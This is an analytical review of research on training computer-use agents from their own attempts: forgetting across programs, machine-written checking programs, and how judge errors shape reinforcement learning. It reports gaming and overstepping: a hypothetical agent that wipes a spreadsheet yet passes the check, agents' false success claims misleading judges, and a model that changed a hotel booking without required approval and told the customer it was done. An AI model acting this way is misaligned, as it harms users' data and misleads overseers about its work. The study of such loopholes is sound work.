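Practice in one program usually helped in the others too. The largest loss was 4.1 points, little more than one task, in Celestia after UI-TARS-1.5 practised in Calc. Some of what the agents learned was general: after one round in Impress or Calc, Qwen3-VL scored 66.7% in Thunderbird, the same as after one round in Thunderbird itself.

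Xue and colleagues also compared tasks matched to the agent's level with an equal number of new tasks written without regard to that level, which the WebRL study did not do. After three rounds in Impress, UI-TARS-1.5 scored 40.7% with matched tasks and 36.4% with unmatched ones. When it kept practising the first round's tasks, it finished at 32.6%, barely above its starting score. New tasks and suitable difficulty therefore each seem to add about four points, although each difference amounts to only four or five test tasks.

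### Several programs in sequence

ACuRL has neither the KL penalty nor the store of old successes that WebRL used to limit forgetting. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL across five programs. The model was never trained on Thunderbird in this sequence.

| Latest program learned | Impress | KAlgebra | Calc | Celestia | Writer | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 18.9 | 51.1 |
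| Impress | 39.2 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 11.1 | 24.9 | 64.5 |
| KAlgebra | 35.8 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 11.1 | 19.7 | 71.1 |
| Calc | 35.4 | 22.6 | 19.7 | 14.2 | 18.1 | 68.9 |
| Celestia | 33.9 | 25.8 | 19.3 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 71.1 |
| Writer | 37.3 | 24.7 | 18.7 | 17.2 | 25.7 | 66.7 |

The agent finished above its starting point in every program, and its average score rose from 22.0% to 31.7%. It did forget some of what it learned along the way. Its score in Impress fell by 5.3 points, then recovered most of that loss after practice in Writer, which belongs to the same office suite. Practice in Impress had raised the agent's score in Writer, but that gain disappeared after practice in two more programs.

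UI-TARS-1.5 retained less. It gained 9.6 points in Impress, then lost 6.8 of them while learning KAlgebra and Calc. Even with a training stage in Calc, it finished at 6.6% there, compared with 6.5% before any training. Its average across the six programs still reached a new high of 25.9%, because it improved in Thunderbird and Celestia. The average weights each program equally, so a single Thunderbird task counts as much as seven Impress tasks. Xue and colleagues' claim that ACuRL avoids catastrophic forgetting holds for the average, but the agent can still lose most of its gain in an individual program.

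*Selective Knowledge Control for Continual Learning of GUI Agents Over Application Streams* (Shang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the same UI-TARS model, trained with GRPO on OSWorld's programs one after another. The baseline agent's score in the media player VLC fell from 37.3% to 29.4% as it learned two more programs, but this is a difference of only four successes in 51 attempts.

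Their analysis also explains when forgetting occurs. If training on the new program has gradient g and learning rate η, one small update changes the loss on an old program by approximately

−η · (∇L_old · g)

When the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss rises. Shang and colleagues therefore identify the neurons that mattered most for earlier programs. They block updates to any of these neurons that the new program does not activate. For the rest, they remove the part of the update that lies along directions of earlier learning.

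Reinforcement learning may itself limit forgetting. In a preliminary comparison on a small model, *CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that imitating demonstrations taught a new GUI task quickly but overwrote an old one. Reinforcement learning with GRPO preserved more of the old skill but learned the new one more slowly.

### Which parameters changed

Xue and colleagues compared the models' parameters before and after training and found that about 80% were effectively unchanged. Within the image-processing part of the model, the first layer changed most, and within the language part, the first one or two layers changed least. Agents trained on different programs shared 35% to 45% of their significantly changed parameters, and the overlap was greatest in the middle layers of the language part. The researchers suggest that small, partly shared changes explain why skills transfer between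 programs and survive later training.

The measurement supports this explanation only weakly. A parameter counted as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001, while the learning rate was 0.000001. With the usual optimisers, one update moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate, so a parameter would need about ten updates in the same direction to count. Some of the stability may therefore reflect small updates. Shared changes could also cause interference, since training on a later program can overwrite them.

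Shang and colleagues tested the roles of neurons more directly by undoing their updates. This lowered the agent's performance mainly on one program if only that program activated the neurons strongly, and on two programs if both did.

### After an update or a move to Windows

Changing the operating system, software version or screen resolution lowered agents' scores by up to 51% on the same test tasks. Xue and colleagues then ran three rounds of ACuRL in the changed Calc environments. Scores rose by 145% after the move from Ubuntu to Windows, by up to 145% after version changes and by up to 77% after resolution changes.

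These are relative gains from low scores. If a change cut Qwen3-VL's 15.3% in Calc by 51%, to 7.5%, a gain of 145% would bring it to 18.4%. Three rounds also raised its score in the unchanged Calc by 58%, so part of the gain probably comes from ordinary practice rather than recovery from the change. Xue and colleagues do not report how the adapted agents performed in the old versions, so the results show that an agent can learn in a changed program but not whether it forgets the earlier version.

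An interface change can also affect the judge. CUAJudge compares two screens from the same version, so it should not mistake a redesign for a change the agent made. But its prompt includes an instruction to fail attempts that use the wrong function of the software, and GPT-5-mini's knowledge of those functions may be out of date. A lower resolution can also make a spreadsheet cell unreadable to both the agent and the judge.

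Xue and colleagues did not measure the judge's accuracy before and after any of these changes. The gains in Calc are indirect evidence that the judge remained useful, since training with a very poor judge had lowered the agent's score in SEAgent. But the gains do not rule out a large rise in false positives.

SEAgent provides some evidence on how accurately judges assess tasks in unfamiliar programs. Its judge was trained only on Chrome tasks, and its precision was 4.6 points lower on professional and office programs than on OSWorld as a whole. But Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which had no such training, showed a similar drop of 4.2 points. Harder cases or fewer real successes may therefore explain the drop better than unfamiliar software. Neither result covers new versions of programs already familiar to the judge.

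### Was SEAgent's setting too simple?

Xue and colleagues object that SEAgent ignores software changes, focuses on specialists in single programs and learns from single steps. They are right about software changes. Sun and colleagues cite software updates as a motive in their summary for the 2026 ICML conference, but the Android apps they add to their evaluation there are additional programs, not changed versions of familiar ones.

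SEAgent also produced a generalist for five programs, so the point about specialists is overstated. But the generalist trained on all five together, so it never had to learn a new program without forgetting an old one.

SEAgent learns from single steps, but the evidence that this hurts its performance is mixed. In Xue and colleagues' comparison, ACuRL scored 44.5% in Impress, while SEAgent scored 31.9%. The two tied in Writer, SEAgent led by one point in KAlgebra, and ACuRL led by nine points, or three tasks, in Celestia. All these tests used unchanged software, so they do not show that SEAgent would perform worse than ACuRL after an update.

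Xue and colleagues also claim that ACuRL needs much less computation than SEAgent, because it takes 225 training steps and SEAgent takes about 1,000. The steps are not comparable, because one ACuRL step involves 128 complete attempts in live software, whereas SEAgent trains on single screens from stored attempts. SEAgent's original agent made 912 recorded attempts in Impress, about a thirtieth of the number ACuRL's settings require.

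### SAGE: when to distrust stored instructions

Some agents store written instructions from earlier exploration and consult them during later tasks, but these instructions go out of date when an app changes. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 176 tasks across old and new versions of 20 popular apps and found that only 44% kept exactly the same route.

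SAGE (September 2026) trains agents on deliberately damaged instructions. It deletes steps, inserts irrelevant ones, replaces the end of a route or swaps in the route for a different task. Because SAGE introduces the damage itself, it can determine whether the agent should follow the instructions, use part of them or ignore them. The agent learns to state which it will do before it acts.

On real changes between app versions, the agents recognised reliable instructions with an average F1 score of 91, but did much worse at recognising instructions to use in part (59) or ignore (64). In live tests on AndroidWorld, stored instructions lowered the success rate of a conventionally trained Qwen3-VL agent by 6.8 points and that of the SAGE agent by 2.6. On MobileWorld, another phone benchmark, the same instructions lowered the conventional agent's rate by 6.2 points and raised the SAGE agent's by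 7.7.

These figures compare each agent with its own performance without instructions, which may overstate SAGE's gains. Its agents always had instructions during training, so working without them is unfamiliar. On recorded screens, even instructions for the wrong task raised the step accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter SAGE agent by 6.1 points, which suggests that part of the measured benefit comes from a weak baseline.

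## EvoCUA: a checking program written with every task

ACuRL's judge has to infer from screenshots whether the agent did what the task asked. A program that reads the machine's files can often settle the matter directly, but someone has to write it. In January 2026, researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan and several universities gave that job to an AI model. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, a different group from ACuRL's, generated tens of thousands of desktop tasks, each with its own checking program. The agent's reward for an attempt at instruction g is

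R = 1 if V_g(s_T) is true, and 0 otherwise

Here s_T is the state of the machine when the attempt ends, and V_g is the checking program for that instruction. Like the judges in WebRL and SEAgent, these programs stay fixed while the agent learns, but they can be wrong from the start.

### A renamed file and a changed cell

Suppose the instruction is to rename report.xlsx on the desktop to report_final.xlsx and change cell B4 from 1,150 to 1,250. A simple checking program would test three conditions:

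1. The desktop contains report_final.xlsx.
2. It no longer contains report.xlsx.
3. Cell B4 in the new file holds 1,250.

An agent that renames the file and types the number but forgets to save fails the third condition, because the file on disk still holds 1,150. The last screenshot shows 1,250 in the correct cell, so a judge that checks only the screen could easily pass this attempt.

Suppose the agent opens a blank spreadsheet, types 1,250 into B4, saves it as report_final.xlsx and deletes the original. The reward is 1 because all three conditions hold, even though the rest of the user's data is gone.

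The obvious fix, comparing every other cell with the original, can make the program fail correct attempts. If B10 contains a total that includes B4, it should change when B4 does, and a program that checks for the old total will reject the correct result. A program that compares whole files byte by byte may fail every attempt, because spreadsheet software often stores the time of the last save in the file.

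### Generating and validating the checks

Xue and colleagues first divided the use of common desktop programs into small skills, such as sorting data or making a chart, and combined these with user roles, such as a teacher preparing slides. Scripts produced documents with varying names, prices and dates. The researchers also added real files from the internet, which are messier.

A model that reads text and images is given a role, some skills and some files, and writes the instruction, the correct final files and the checking program. The system immediately runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and returns the output and any error messages to the model. This repeats until the code runs and passes a quality review.

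A reference agent then attempts each task, and both the checking program and a reward model score its attempts. If the two pass rates differ widely, people inspect a sample and correct the generation process if the program is wrong. EvoCUA still uses a reward model, then, but to find bad tasks rather than to reward the agent.

This comparison misses some errors. A program that wrongly passes one attempt and wrongly fails another has the same pass rate as an accurate one. The comparison would also miss the blank-spreadsheet loophole unless the reference agent used it, and a later agent may try things the reference agent never did. Xue and colleagues report finding "hallucinated validators" among the generated programs, but do not give an error rate for the programs that remained.

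Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUA-Gym* that when one model writes both the solution and the check, the check tends to retrace how the model built its solution instead of testing whether the task is complete. In their system, one agent builds the starting state and a correct final state. A second agent writes the check from the instruction and those two states, without access to the first agent's scripts. Both agents keep revising until the check tells the states apart. This guards against a shared misreading of the task, but it tests the check on only two states. The three-condition program above rejects the untouched file and accepts the correct one, so it would pass this test despite its loophole. Wang and colleagues therefore also filter the tasks with a vote among language models, which rate the risk of hacking among other things, and with trial runs by a strong agent.

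Their dataset contains 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, of which 94 are imitation web applications. Real websites were unsuitable because they require logins, limit the number of requests and offer no way to inspect or reset their state. Training on about a third of the tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter model from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified and from 40.8% to 44.5% on WebArena, which was not used in training. *SCALECUA* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Z.AI, generated more than 24,000 tasks with checks but counted only about 3,000 as high-quality material for reinforcement learning.

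### Collecting attempts and learning from them

Meituan's infrastructure can run more than 100,000 sandboxes at once. The researchers had to fix a keyboard setting that mixed up the "<" and ">" keys, and install extra fonts so that documents kept their normal layout. Without such fixes, an agent can do a task correctly and still fail the check.

Training starts with about 1,000 good trajectories, mostly to teach the agent the format of its actions and reasoning. The agent then attempts the generated tasks, with more attempts for harder ones. The system has a series of budgets k₁, k₂, … and a falling series of required success rates τ₁, τ₂, …, and uses the smallest budget that meets its requirement:

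K* = kᵢ, for the smallest i with SR(kᵢ) ≥ τᵢ

SR(kᵢ) is the success rate over kᵢ attempts. If the first budget were four attempts and the required rate were 75%, a task the agent solved three times would get no more attempts, but one it solved only once would. The extra attempts provide examples of difficult tasks, but they also give the agent more chances to find a loophole by accident.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the attempts that pass. A judge model first removes unnecessary steps from them, because agents trained on unfiltered successes tended to click the same spot endlessly. The checking program can't detect these steps because it evaluates only the end of the attempt.

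Failures enter training through direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. The system compares a failed attempt with a successful one and looks for the first step where the agent took a different action from an equivalent state. In the spreadsheet example, the successful attempt might right-click the file to rename it, while the failed one double-clicks and opens it. This yields two training pairs. At the first screen, the agent should prefer the right-click to the double-click. At the next, it should prefer noticing that the wrong window has opened to carrying on regardless. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, DPO minimises

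L = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

where π is the new agent, π_ref is the version before this training, β controls the strength of the preference and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as w gains probability relative to l. A model either adapts the preferred response from the successful attempt or writes a new one. At this stage the agent therefore learns partly from a model's opinion of what it should have done, and not only from the program's verdict.

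### OSWorld results by stage

EvoCUA's main agent has 32 billion parameters and completed 56.7% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with up to 50 steps each. Its base model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 41.0% with up to 100 steps. The running totals below add the reported gains to the base model's score.

| Stage | Gain in points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 41.0 |
| Fuller set of mouse and keyboard actions | 4.8 | 45.8 |
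| Initial trajectories | 2.6 | 48.5 |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 3.1 | 51.6 |
| DPO on failures | 3.2 | 54.8 |
| Second round of both | 1.9 | 56.7 |

Almost half of the improvement came before the agent learned from its own attempts. The largest gain came from a better set of actions, which included holding down Shift while clicking. Some spreadsheet tasks are practically impossible without that action. The loop added 8.2 points. In its second round, the agent solved only about seven more tasks out of 369, but another base model, OpenCUA-72B, showed similar gains at each of the last three stages, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

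More attempts helped, with diminishing returns. In a separate experiment that used only fine-tuning on successful attempts, OpenCUA-72B gained 2.6 points from 20,000 training samples, 6.8 from 226,000 and 8.1 from a million.

Xue and colleagues removed tasks that duplicated OSWorld's instructions, starting configurations or checks, so the gain does not come from practising the test itself. Meituan's *EvoCUA* project page also reports 56.5% on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark in a different operating system, compared with 42.9% for the base model. However, the agent's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, fell from 78.1% to 68.1%. Xue and colleagues attribute this drop to a poor match between the general-purpose training data and the base model.

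The results show that generated checks are good enough to train a much better agent. But none of the ablations replaces the checks with a reward model on the same tasks, so the results don't show how the two compare.

### EvoCUA-1.5: learning during the attempts

EvoCUA was trained on stored attempts. *EvoCUA-1.5* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) added online reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps making new attempts as it learns. Its method, step-level policy optimization (STEPO), is a variant of GRPO for agents that cannot keep a whole attempt in context.

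EvoCUA's agent sees its five latest screenshots and only text for earlier steps, so its input changes at every step. Training therefore has to treat each step as a separate example, which gives long attempts too much weight. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 10 steps and three fail after 30 steps each. GRPO's advantages are +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If every step carried the full advantage, the success would contribute 17 in total and the failures −52. STEPO divides each attempt's advantage by its number of steps, T:

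Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ / Tᵢ

The totals are then +1.73 and −1.73. Each step of a short success also gets more credit than a step of a long one, which encourages efficiency, but each step of a long failure gets a smaller penalty than a step of a short one. Xue and colleagues, who proposed STEPO in the first EvoCUA paper, think this smaller penalty usefully encourages exploration. STEPO clearly outperformed GRPO in their early test, but GRPO was a weak baseline there because it trained only on the final trajectory, with its earlier steps compressed.

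EvoCUA-1.5 also selects tasks according to how often the current agent passes them. Its curriculum mixes tasks at a learnable level, replays of rare successes on hard tasks, and a controlled number of impossible tasks. The impossible tasks are included because an agent should report when it cannot carry out a request. The first EvoCUA learned to recognise failure quickly, but it needed a careful balance of examples to learn when to declare success. Too many successes in the data made it stop early.

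The new agent scored 63.2% on OSWorld-Verified, 6.5 points more than EvoCUA-32B. That gain comes from the new algorithm, task selection and curriculum together, so it does not measure the effect of online learning alone.

### UI-Voyager: practising the test's own templates

A benchmark's existing checks can also supply the rewards. In *UI-Voyager*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter phone agent on AndroidWorld, whose programs read the state of the apps to check whether a task succeeded. The agent attempts tasks, the programs filter out failed attempts, and fine-tuning on the successful ones produces the next version. Three rounds raised the success rate from 37% to 73%. Qwen3-VL models of several sizes made the attempts in the first round, so some of that gain may come from imitating larger models.

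A second stage learns from the failures. Like EvoCUA, it looks for the point where a failed attempt diverges from a successful one, but it does so without a judge model. It shrinks the screenshots to small greyscale images and treats two screens as the same if their structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look, reaches a threshold. In one maze task, both attempts reached the same screen at step 12, where the failed one pressed "Right", into a wall, and the successful one pressed "Down". The agent then trains on the failed attempt's history followed by the successful attempt's reasoning and action. This raised the success rate to 81.0%, while GRPO and an older reinforcement learning method levelled off at about 76% from the same starting point. The method assumes that matching screens mean identical situations, which is not always true. For example, two phones can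 show the same note but have different text on the clipboard, so "paste" is the right action on only one of them.

UI-Voyager does train on the kinds of task it is tested on. Lin and colleagues made more than 7,000 training tasks by changing details such as dates, quantities and file names in AndroidWorld's own templates. They tested the agent on the benchmark's 116 tasks with randomised details. The result shows that the agent can handle new details in familiar tasks, but its narrow lead over the reported human score of 80.0% is weak evidence of how well it uses phones in general. Training and testing also share the same checking programs, so if the agent had learned to exploit a flaw in one of them, the test would have counted the exploit as a success. EvoCUA's test is more independent, because people wrote OSWorld's checks, which differ from those used in training.

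### How often checking programs are wrong

Even checks that people write for benchmarks are often wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and found that 23 of the verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of those attempts the agent had completed the task, and in the other seven the task itself was broken.

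| Benchmark | Failures examined | Task completed | Task broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

When OSWorld's programs erred, they mostly rejected valid solutions that their writers had not foreseen. One broken task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine with no battery. The OSWorld attempts used the revised version announced in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), so these errors remained after the revision. WorkArena, which checks specific fields in business records, had no detected errors, but 24 cases are too few to show that it has none.

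The overall error rate depends on who judges the attempts. Two AI models labelled all 150, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the two models and two groups each considered between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong. In live OSWorld tests, *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier that explores the software before giving its verdict, passed 28 attempts that the official program had failed. The official program was wrong in about 18 of those cases.

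When the checking program wrongly fails an attempt, it does limited harm if the agent trains only on successes, because the system discards the attempt. The harm is greater in GRPO. If two of four attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1. If the program rejects one of them, that attempt's advantage becomes −0.58, and the agent learns to avoid a method that works. In EvoCUA's DPO stage, correct actions from such an attempt could also become the rejected half of a training pair.

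The audit did not examine attempts that passed, so it gives no estimate of false positives, which put bad behaviour directly into the training data. It also did not cover machine-written checks like EvoCUA's, which may be better or worse than human-written ones.

### Checking what should not have changed

One defence against loopholes such as the blank spreadsheet is to test for unwanted changes as well as wanted ones. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, did this in ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment for agents that handle customer service and internal support. These agents call software tools directly and do not use a graphical interface. After each attempt, m separate checks examine the final records, any side effects and, for some tasks, the agent's reply. Each check cᵢ gives 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

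V = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₘ

A single failed check therefore makes the reward 0.

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), Microsoft's account of the training results, gives the example of a traveller who wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the request as solved and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, the model left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts.

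Across the benchmark's 507 tasks, the model's average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the number of tasks it completed in all 20 attempts nearly tripled, from 38 to 107. Training on final-state rewards thus made the model more reliable as well as more capable, although it still failed at least once on about four fifths of the tasks.

These checks work well partly because Li and colleagues chose tasks to suit them. They built the databases themselves, specified the changes each policy forbids and removed tasks whose outcomes a program could not verify. A program cannot tell from stored records whether an agent succeeded in making a presentation clearer or a complaint more polite. The researchers also cannot read the server where a real social network records a post.

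## OS-Themis: what the judge's errors do to training

When no program can check a task, a self-improvement loop relies on a model that judges screenshots and sometimes gets them wrong. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much those mistakes matter by training the same phone agents in the same way with different judges. Their own judge, which they designed to accept few failed attempts as successes, produced the best agents. A second group later ran a similar comparison with another agent and found almost no difference between the judges.

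### Three ways to judge screenshots

The oldest of these judges looks at one screen at a time. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a phone agent on search and shopping tasks on live websites. After each action, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro decided whether the new screen showed that the task was done, and the first yes ended the attempt with a reward of 1. On shopping tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 17.7% to 67.2%. The same judge scored the final test, but human evaluators found similar success rates. Bai and colleagues put the judge's average error at 2.8%, but they describe comparing overall success rates, where a false positive and a missed success cancel out.

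A judge of this kind cannot check the headline task, which requires comparing two screens. It can also err on each screen it checks. If it mistakes 3% of unfinished screens for finished ones, independently each time, it will pass 46% of failed attempts that last 20 steps.

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge all the screenshots at once but leaves out the agent's own text, because the agent's false claims of success misled the judge. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answers four times, and an attempt passes only if all four answers are yes.

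The four answers are far from independent. On a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, a single answer recognised 61.7% of the successes. If the answers were independent, all four would be yes for only 14% of successes, but the unanimous vote recognised 51.1%. The vote still removed about 40% of the false positives, but it also lost about 17% of the successes that a single answer had recognised.

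OS-Themis divides the work among four roles, each with its own prompt:

1. The Selector reads the written record of the attempt and picks milestones, the steps that determine whether the task succeeded. For each one, it writes down what the screen should show afterwards.
2. The Verifier compares the screenshots before and after each milestone and decides whether the agent reached it.
3. The Reviewer looks for gaps in this evidence, such as a requirement that the milestones do not cover. The Selector and Verifier then check its objections, for at most two rounds.
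4. The Judge reads the whole exchange and passes or fails the attempt.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note. The Verifier approved all four milestones, so the attempt would have passed without further review. The Reviewer then objected that the agent had typed a small "w", had not saved the file and had put the cursor in the wrong place. After checking these points, OS-Themis marked the attempt as failed.

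This procedure uses about 14 model calls and 165,000 input tokens per attempt. It takes about two minutes, but the agent can start its next attempts in the meantime, and collecting one batch of attempts takes nearly an hour anyway.

### Accuracy on 1,409 attempts

To test the judges, Li and colleagues collected 1,409 attempts by eight agents on phones, websites and three desktop operating systems. The checking programs of existing benchmarks labelled 700 attempts as successes and 709 as failures. All three judges in the table use the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The last column, which is derived from the other figures, shows the share of failed attempts that each judge passed.

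| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | 67.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 34 |
| ZeroGUI | 79.6 | 85.5 | 70.9 | 12 |
| OS-Themis | 88.0 | 92.8 | 82.3 | 6 |

OS-Themis marked about 45 failed attempts as successful, compared with 84 for ZeroGUI and 242 for DigiRL. Some of the 45 may have been successful, since checking programs sometimes reject valid solutions.

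The comparison is unfair to ZeroGUI. Li and colleagues gave it only the last two screenshots and described this as its original configuration, but Yang and colleagues had used all the screenshots. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, repeated the test with ten screenshots. ZeroGUI's average accuracy over eight underlying models rose from 79.1% to 85.0%, above the 82.7% that OS-Themis reached with the same limit. OS-Themis still had higher precision (88.0%, compared with 84.9% for ZeroGUI), but its recall was nine points lower.

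### Giving up recall for precision

Li and colleagues removed parts of OS-Themis one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88.0 | 92.8 | 82.3 |
| Reviewer gives suggestions instead of looking for faults | 87.8 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| No Reviewer | 86.9 | 85.7 | 88.4 |
| No stated goal for each milestone | 86.9 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| No Selector, so the Verifier checks every step | 83.3 | 79.7 | 88.9 |
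| No Verifier | 81.9 | 77.2 | 90.1 |
| No Judge, so every milestone must succeed | 52.5 | 89.7 | 5.0 |

Most parts of OS-Themis make its verdicts stricter. The Reviewer, for example, raises precision by seven points and lowers recall by six, while accuracy hardly changes. Li and colleagues chose the fault-finding version over the more balanced one because they expected false positives to harm training more than false negatives would.

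The Judge has the opposite effect. Without it, OS-Themis fails any attempt with a failed milestone and recognises only 5% of successes, because successful agents often make a mistake and recover. Since even successful attempts contain mistakes, *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) filters individual steps, discarding wrong ones from successful attempts and keeping correct ones from failed attempts.

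### Are false positives worse than missed successes?

The appendix of OS-Themis supports the preference for precision with a simple model. On a given task, the agent either succeeds, with probability p, or fails. The judge passes a success with probability r, its recall, and a failure with probability f. The average reward is then

J = p·r + (1 − p)·f = f + (r − f)·p

Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, change the agent in the direction that increases the average reward. The agent's behaviour affects only p, so this direction is

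∇J = (r − f)·∇p

As long as r is larger than f, training pushes the agent towards success, but more weakly than with a perfect judge. With r = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the push is 60% as strong. If the judge passes failures as often as successes, there is no push.

Li and colleagues conclude that once recall is adequate, a small loss of recall is worth a larger fall in false positives. The formula supports this, since the Reviewer lowers r by 6.1 points and f by about 8.3, which raises r − f from 73.8 to 76.0 points. But the formula weights r and f equally, so it does not penalise false positives more than missed successes. On a benchmark with equal numbers of successes and failures, r − f is twice the accuracy minus one, so the model favours the more accurate judge even if it is less precise.

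False positives can still be worse for reasons the model leaves out. With GRPO and groups of four, an agent that succeeds 18% of the time fails every attempt in 45% of its groups. A judge with f = 0.2 passes some but not all of the failures in 59% of these groups, so in about 27% of all groups the agent learns to prefer one failure over another. The opposite mistake, failing some attempts in a group of four successes, is very rare because this agent almost never produces such a group. For an agent that usually succeeds, missed successes are the greater problem.

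The model also assumes only one kind of failure. Suppose the judge passes 82% of successes and 3% of ordinary failures, but always passes one kind of failure, such as typing the right text into the wrong file. If that kind makes up 4% of all failures, the judge's overall f is about 7%, which looks excellent. Yet this kind of failure earns a higher average reward than a real success, so training can make it more common. An average error rate therefore cannot show whether a judge is safe to train against for long.

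Yang and colleagues tested the question directly. They trained the same agent with different versions of their judge and measured its success on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 44.3 | 74.5 | 24.0 |
| All screenshots | 53.7 | 61.7 | 25.6 |
| All screenshots and the unanimous vote | 61.5 | 51.1 | 27.2 |

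The agent did better with more precise judges, even though those judges had lower recall. But the gaps of 1.6 points are small, and three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

False positives may also have made Yang and colleagues' main agent worse at recognising impossible tasks. OSWorld includes 30 of these, on which the agent should report failure. After training that included practice on the test tasks with the model as judge, the agent's overall score rose from 17.7% to 20.2%. Its score on the possible tasks rose more, from 11.3% to 15.8%. These figures imply that its score on the impossible tasks fell from about 90% to 70%. The researchers suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge knew too little about the software to recognise an impossible task.

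### How failures fill a training set

Precision matters most directly when the agent imitates the attempts that pass. The share of correct attempts in such a training set is the judge's precision:

p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

UI-Genie's agent raised its success rate on AndroidLab from about 18% to about 39%. At 18%, a hypothetical judge that passes 80% of successes and 20% of failures would pass 144 successes and 164 failures in every 1,000 attempts, so only 47% of the training set would be correct. The table also shows the result with the rates OS-Themis achieved on its benchmark, and the most failures a judge with 80% recall can pass while keeping 80% of the training set correct.

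| Agent's success rate | Correct with the invented rates | Correct with OS-Themis's rates | Failures the judge may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 72% | 89% | 12.8% |
| 18% | 47% | 74% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 17% | 41% | 1.1% |

Harder tasks therefore need a much stricter judge. Precision would rise as the agent improves, but a curriculum that keeps adding harder tasks can cancel that gain. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the judge is equally accurate on hard and easy tasks. UI-Genie's reward model, for example, did much worse on long tasks.

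OS-Themis shows the same effect on real data. Its precision was 92.8% on its own benchmark but 76.1% on AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,106 web attempts of which only 27% succeeded. It passed about 6% of the failures on both. Precision was lower on AgentRewardBench because successes were rarer and OS-Themis recognised only 54.4% of them. Li and colleagues attribute the low recall partly to attempts in which the agent wrote no reasoning, so OS-Themis apparently relies on the kind of text that ZeroGUI removes.

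A training set that is 47% correct is still much better than the agent's own 18% success rate, so imitating it may help. But the failures it contains are the ones the judge mistook for successes, so they are not a random sample.

### The same agents with different judges

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They used GRPO, with four attempts at each of 96 phone tasks that a larger model had written. For each version, they changed only the judge. The table gives the success rates on AndroidWorld, which checks the results with its own programs. The sizes in brackets are those of the judge model.

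| Judge in training | 4B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| SEAgent's World State Model | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| ZeroGUI (235B) | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| OS-Themis (8B) | 50.9 | 53.4 |
| OS-Themis (235B) | 51.3 | 54.7 |

With 116 tasks, each task is worth 0.86 points, so OS-Themis's lead over the next best judge is about four tasks with the smaller agent and three or four with the larger one. Li and colleagues report a single score for each trained agent, without error bars. Some scores, such as 45.3%, do not match a whole number of tasks, so they may be averages of several tests or include partial credit. Repeated tests would reduce the noise from testing, but not the noise from training each agent only once.

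Lim and colleagues changed only the random seed and found that this noise can be large. Even without retraining, an agent often gets different results on the same task. The larger agent that Bu and colleagues trained averaged 47.4% on OSWorld over four runs but completed only 33.8% of the tasks in all four, so it must have completed at least 18% of the tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

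No single gap between judges is convincing, but the ranking across both agents is stronger evidence. The two versions of OS-Themis ranked first and second of the four judges with each agent, which would happen about once in 36 experiments if the judge made no difference. OS-Themis also did better with an 8-billion-parameter model than ZeroGUI did with one about thirty times larger, which suggests that the procedure can matter more than model size. But ZeroGUI was probably limited to two screenshots here as well, so its full version might have done better.

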